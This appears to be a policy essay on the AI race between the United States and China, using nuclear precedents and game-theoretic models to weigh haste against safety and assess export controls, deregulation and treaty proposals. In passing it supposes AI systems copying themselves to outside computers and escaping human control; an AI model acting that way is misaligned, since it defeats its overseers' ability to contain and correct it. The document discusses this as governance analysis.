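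Nuclear safety regulation shows how a government can act quickly under ordinary law. In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down after finding an error in the calculations of whether their pipes would withstand an earthquake. It did not have to claim that the nation's survival was at stake, because Congress had given it the power years earlier. Congress could give an AI regulator similar power to stop a training run or withdraw a model, but it would have to pass the law before an emergency. The regulator would also need to know which faults are serious enough to justify using that power, as the reactor engineers did.

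## Where defence against collapse and defence against a rival state conflict

A government's defences against a rival state can make a collapse more likely, but if it slows down to prevent a collapse, it may fall behind the rival. How sharply the two aims conflict depends on the measure the government chooses.

| Case | Threat named | Referent object | Nuclear precedent | Measure | Outcome so far |
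|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement and agency for AI | Collapse | Humanity | IAEA | Inspection of projects above a threshold | UN panel and dialogue, without inspectors |
| Chip export controls | Rival state | United States and its allies | Controls on fissile material | Licences for chips and remote access | In force since 2022, partly relaxed, then extended |
| State project to build AGI | Mainly a rival state | United States and the "free world" | Manhattan Project | Crash programme under government control | Not begun |
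| MAIM | Both | Rival states and humanity | Mutual assured destruction | Threats to sabotage a bid for superintelligence | No government has adopted it |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Collapse | Humanity | Baruch Plan, NPT | Ban on training above a compute limit | Draft only |
| Order of June 2026 | Rival state | United States | "Born secret" information | Licence for foreign access to two models | Lifted after 18 days |
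| US–China channel | Accidents and misuse | Both countries | Hotline, accidents agreement of 1971 | Dialogue and warnings of incidents | Agreed, with details unsettled |

All seven proposals borrow from nuclear history, but governments have acted on only some of them. The chip controls and the June order restricted what foreigners could buy or use. The incident channel imposes no restrictions, and none of these measures limits how powerful a system American or Chinese companies may build at home. An inspecting agency or a treaty would impose such a limit to protect humanity, but neither has the backing of Washington or Beijing.

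This pattern may partly reflect what the US could do alone. It could control chips and models under laws it already had, whereas an agency or a treaty would need China's consent. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that officials care more about rivals than about collapse.

The state project and MAIM offer opposite ways to deal with both threats. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get ahead and then use its lead to be careful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make every state afraid to try to get ahead. Both plans depend on how competition affects how careful developers are, which researchers have modelled mathematically.

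### What makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model, cited by most later work, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

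A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The model then gives the level of safety each team chooses in a Nash equilibrium.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

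or complete safety if the result is above 1. More enmity or more teams means less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skimping on precautions gains little when talent makes most of the difference. With μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
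| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. The number of teams is hard to determine in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects could not afford a leading model today, although falling compute requirements may let some of them compete again.

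Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities does harm in their model, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more mixed effect. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless small differences in performance largely decide who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' finding on information is therefore less secure than their finding on enmity, which other models support.

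### A game with two states

An example with invented probabilities shows how enmity changes a government's choice. Two states racing to build AGI each choose care or haste. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if a careful state wins and 30 per cent if a hasty one does. States that make the same choice have even odds of winning, but a hasty state beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each state values its own success at 1, its rival's at 1 − *e* and disaster at 0, where *e* is the level of enmity.

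A hasty state that faces a careful one can therefore expect

0.8 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.74 − 0.18*e*

The same method gives the other three values:

| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.9 − 0.45*e* | 0.74 − 0.56*e* |
| Haste | 0.74 − 0.18*e* | 0.7 − 0.35*e* |

Against a careful rival, care is the better choice as long as *e* is below about 0.59. Against a hasty rival, care is better only if *e* is below about 0.19. There are thus three ranges:

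- Below 0.19, care is better whatever the rival does.
- Between 0.19 and 0.59, each state does best to copy the other, so both-careful and both-hasty are each stable.
- Above 0.59, haste is better whatever the rival does.

In the top range, both states are still worse off if they both race. At *e* = 0.8, each can expect 0.54 if both are careful and 0.42 if both are hasty. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The middle range is a Stag Hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies both games to the United States and China and hopes they can move from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt.

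In the middle range, a government wants to be careful if it can trust its rival to be careful too, so inspections and regular talks may be enough. Above 0.59, it gains by cheating even when it is certain the rival is keeping its promise. An agreement then needs penalties, unless something lowers *e*.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model of two states that race or pause. It includes three similar situations and a fourth, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In the model, a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the advantage of winning shrinks. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Those two contributors have an interest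 in showing that a pause is rational, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

### What the language of survival does to enmity

The scale from 0 to 1 hides the fact that *e* depends on three judgments. If a government puts the value of winning at *W*, of losing to the rival at *L* and of disaster at *D*, then

*e* = (*W* − *L*) ÷ (*W* − *D*)

Suppose a government starts with *W* = 100, *L* = 60 and *D* = 0. Enmity, *e*, is 0.4, so two careful states can stay careful. Officials then persuade the government that the rival threatens the nation's existence, and it lowers *L* to 20. Enmity rises to 0.8, and haste becomes the better choice although the technology has not changed. Taken literally, the claim that the nation could not survive a rival's victory would lower *L* to *D* and raise *e* to 1.

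Suppose instead that scientists persuade the government that a disaster would be far worse than it had assumed, and it lowers *D* to −150. With *L* still at 60, enmity falls to 40 ÷ 250 = 0.16, and care is better whatever the rival does. Warnings about the rival and warnings about collapse therefore move enmity in opposite directions. This is close to Sears's view that the outcome depends on which fear is stronger.

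A fear of collapse can also encourage haste, however, if a state considers itself safer than its rival. Take a state with no enmity at all that puts the risk from its own haste at 15 per cent and from the rival's at 30. Against a hasty rival, care is still worth 0.74, but haste is now worth

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.775

A state may race to build AGI because it believes it would be safer than its rival and could prevent a disaster by getting there first. Both states may reason this way, and at least one of them must be wrong about being the safer one.

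The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a common argument that the United States should race because China will race regardless. In the original game, a rival's haste justifies a state's own haste only if the state also has enmity above 0.19 or believes that its own haste is safer than the rival's. Anyone who makes the argument should therefore say how bad a Chinese success would be compared with a disaster, and why American haste would be less dangerous than Chinese haste.

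### When safety research raises the risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. They find that making the riskiest technologies safer may do little good, or even do harm, if competitors are not yet deploying them. This is because of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks with something once it becomes safer.

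Suppose that, in the two-state game, researchers cut the risk of haste from 30 to 20 per cent and leave the risk of care unchanged. The two thresholds fall from 0.19 and 0.59 to about 0.08 and 0.30. Two states with *e* = 0.4 that were both careful now both choose haste, which doubles the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 per cent. If both had been hasty from the start, the same research would have cut the chance from 30 to 20 per cent.

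This is a reason to choose safety research carefully, not an argument against safety research in general. The result is much better if researchers make precautions quicker instead. If a careful state beats a hasty one 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the risks stay at their original levels, care is the better choice at every level of enmity from 0 to 1. A test that takes a day instead of a month could do more for safety in a race than a safeguard that makes an untested system somewhat less dangerous.

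Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also qualify the idea, found in Hatz's summary of their work, that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. They agree with it when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, because the laggard then avoids risky technology until it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners in a gamble to overtake its rival, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that laggards take more risks, although volunteers in an experiment have much less at stake than governments.

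This matters for export controls because China is both a capable laggard and, by Washington's account, a rival. Controls might discourage it from taking risks if they kept it many years behind, but a gap of seven months could leave it close enough to take them.

### Measures that serve both defences

A state can protect its model weights without making its own systems more dangerous. A rival that cannot steal a model has to build one, which gives the leader more time for tests. The same security keeps the model from terrorists and makes it harder for the model to copy itself to outside computers. However, it does not make a company use the extra time well.

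Warning another government about AI incidents also serves both aims, because it guards against accidental war and alerts that government to a failure its own developers might repeat. A warning does little to weaken the sender's position in the race unless it reveals an unexpected AI capability.

An exchange of benefits could reduce enmity. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side would lose something by leaving. In the two-state game, sharing raises *L*, the value of coming second. The difficulty is finding discoveries valuable enough to satisfy the laggard that do not help it build the technology it has given up.

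### Speed, secrecy and sabotage

The clearest trade-off involves speed. A government that shortens testing to beat a rival is more likely to win, but its own system is also more likely to cause a disaster. If the rival also shortens testing, both face the greater danger without gaining an advantage.

Secrecy is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer when they know less about each other's capabilities, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading system gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they can hold each other to a pace that safety research can match, because each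 knows that the other will speed up if it does. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

A slowdown is harder to sustain when firms hide their internal systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its competitor notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), complicates the case for openness. It studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm waits to see the other stop first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is stable again. A channel through which governments learn of each other's progress might therefore do little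 to encourage restraint if it is slow or unreliable.

A state can guard its models' weights and training methods while disclosing how capable the models are and how it tests them. This would keep thieves from getting the system and still let a rival see whether the state was keeping to an agreed pace. Full wartime secrecy, as in the Manhattan Project, would hide the capabilities and tests too.

Sabotage may delay a project that could cause a collapse. However, the target also learns that its rival is an enemy, which raises *e*, and has a reason to hide its work and finish before the next attack. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough. If it is not, a state that attacks a rival's project when it seems dangerous enough may face the same project later, with less information about it and a more hostile government in charge.

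### What governments have given up for speed

Safety rules may offer evidence of this trade-off. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump began his second term by rescinding Biden's 2023 order on safety reporting. Within days he told officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. The government's July 2025 action plan presented AI as a race to be won.

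Britain and the United States also renamed the institutes they had set up to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to assess cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also to examine foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

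The new names reflect what ministers wanted to emphasise, and the American one replaces "safety" with "innovation", but they are weak evidence that the work became less careful. The British institute continued to study loss of control and announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Both institutes later examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Security against weapons and hackers also overlaps with protection against collapse. The clearer change is in CAISI's instructions, under which one small body must both look for dangers in American models and defend American companies against foreign rules.

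In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the wider policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and be secure. He argues that this belief makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation, and the country is safer overall without it. He thinks all three conditions fail.

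Abiri's best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a government that abolishes a safeguard may gain only a few months. But this does not refute Aschenbrenner's view that a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. Abiri's claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation relies partly on research into environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which supports the milder claim that regulation does little harm to competitiveness.

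He expects weaker oversight to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, to spread the means to build biological weapons in the medium term, and to leave states with AGI they cannot control in the long term. Both a country that removes safeguards and its rivals would face these dangers. The argument is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control, whose effects would cross borders. It is weaker for disinformation, because a government might accept more of it at home in return for an advantage abroad.

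*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares today's policy with the standards of the nuclear age. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, became one of the founders of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed limiting a person's risk of death from nuclear power to about 1 in 10,000 a year, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He wanted experts to measure the risk and democratic institutions to decide how much to accept.

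Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make that decision themselves. These groups invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify the rapid military use of systems that older safety standards would reject. Unreliable models could then weaken the forces they are supposed to strengthen.

Nuclear history shows that a country in an arms race can still set strict limits, at least for power stations. The record on weapons is less encouraging, as the crashes of nuclear-armed bombers in Spain and Greenland illustrate. The arms race lowered standards where the armed forces were in charge. This supports the warning about military AI, but not the idea that the Cold War is a good example for it to follow.

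They blame talk of extinction as well as talk of China, whereas in the two-state game a greater fear of disaster usually makes states more careful. Both can be right, because fear of disaster can also be a reason to race. A company that says AI might kill everyone, and that only a responsible builder can prevent this, is reasoning like a state that races because it thinks its own rushed work would be safer than its rival's.

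The median machine-learning researcher in the survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. Spread evenly over 50 years, that would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or ten times the limit Starr proposed for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West would distrust the estimate, but anyone who accepts it has reason to support their call for a democratic decision about risk.

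### Can a lead pay for caution?

Supporters of speed can reply that a secure lead is what makes caution affordable. Armstrong and colleagues give this reply some formal support. When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's level of safety is

*s* = lead ÷ *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. With no lead at all, it would take no precautions.

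But safety in the same formula also depends on enmity, *e*. If *e* rises to 1 while the lead stays at 0.4, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. A government that doubles its lead and doubles enmity in the process is no safer than before. The follower's hostility is especially important, because the leader can be cautious only up to the point where the follower would be tempted to cut corners and overtake it. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but Washington has justified them as a way to limit China's military power, which gives Beijing more reason to fear coming second. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether the controls make the race safer on balance.

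The case for extending a lead is therefore strongest when the measures don't threaten the rival, such as better protection of model weights, and weakest when they amount to a public campaign to win at any cost.

### Whether there is one race

The two-state game, like the model of Armstrong and colleagues, assumes a single prize. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, rejects that assumption in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. He sees separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, global influence over technology and standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to the article, yet China could still lead in cheap models and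 factory robots. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into the armed forces and another to bring it into the economy.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, quotes the analyst Dan Wang, who takes a similar view. He doubts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and he prefers to speak of winning "the AI future" because he sees no clear end point to the competition.

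If Kahl and Wang are right, a country can survive coming second in any one contest and partly make up the loss elsewhere. In the two-state game, this raises *L*, lowers *e* and makes care more attractive. If President Trump is right that "Whoever wins AI wins", a remark Kluth quotes, these effects are reversed. The disagreement is partly about the future, because today's competition in chips, models and robots can have several winners even if a superintelligence would later give one country power over the others.

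Kahl's argument weakens the case for haste more than the case for worrying about loss of control. A country can lose control of a system it has built without dominating the world, and with two strong AI powers, this could happen in at least two places. He therefore wants the United States to prepare for a long competition and work with China on shared risks.
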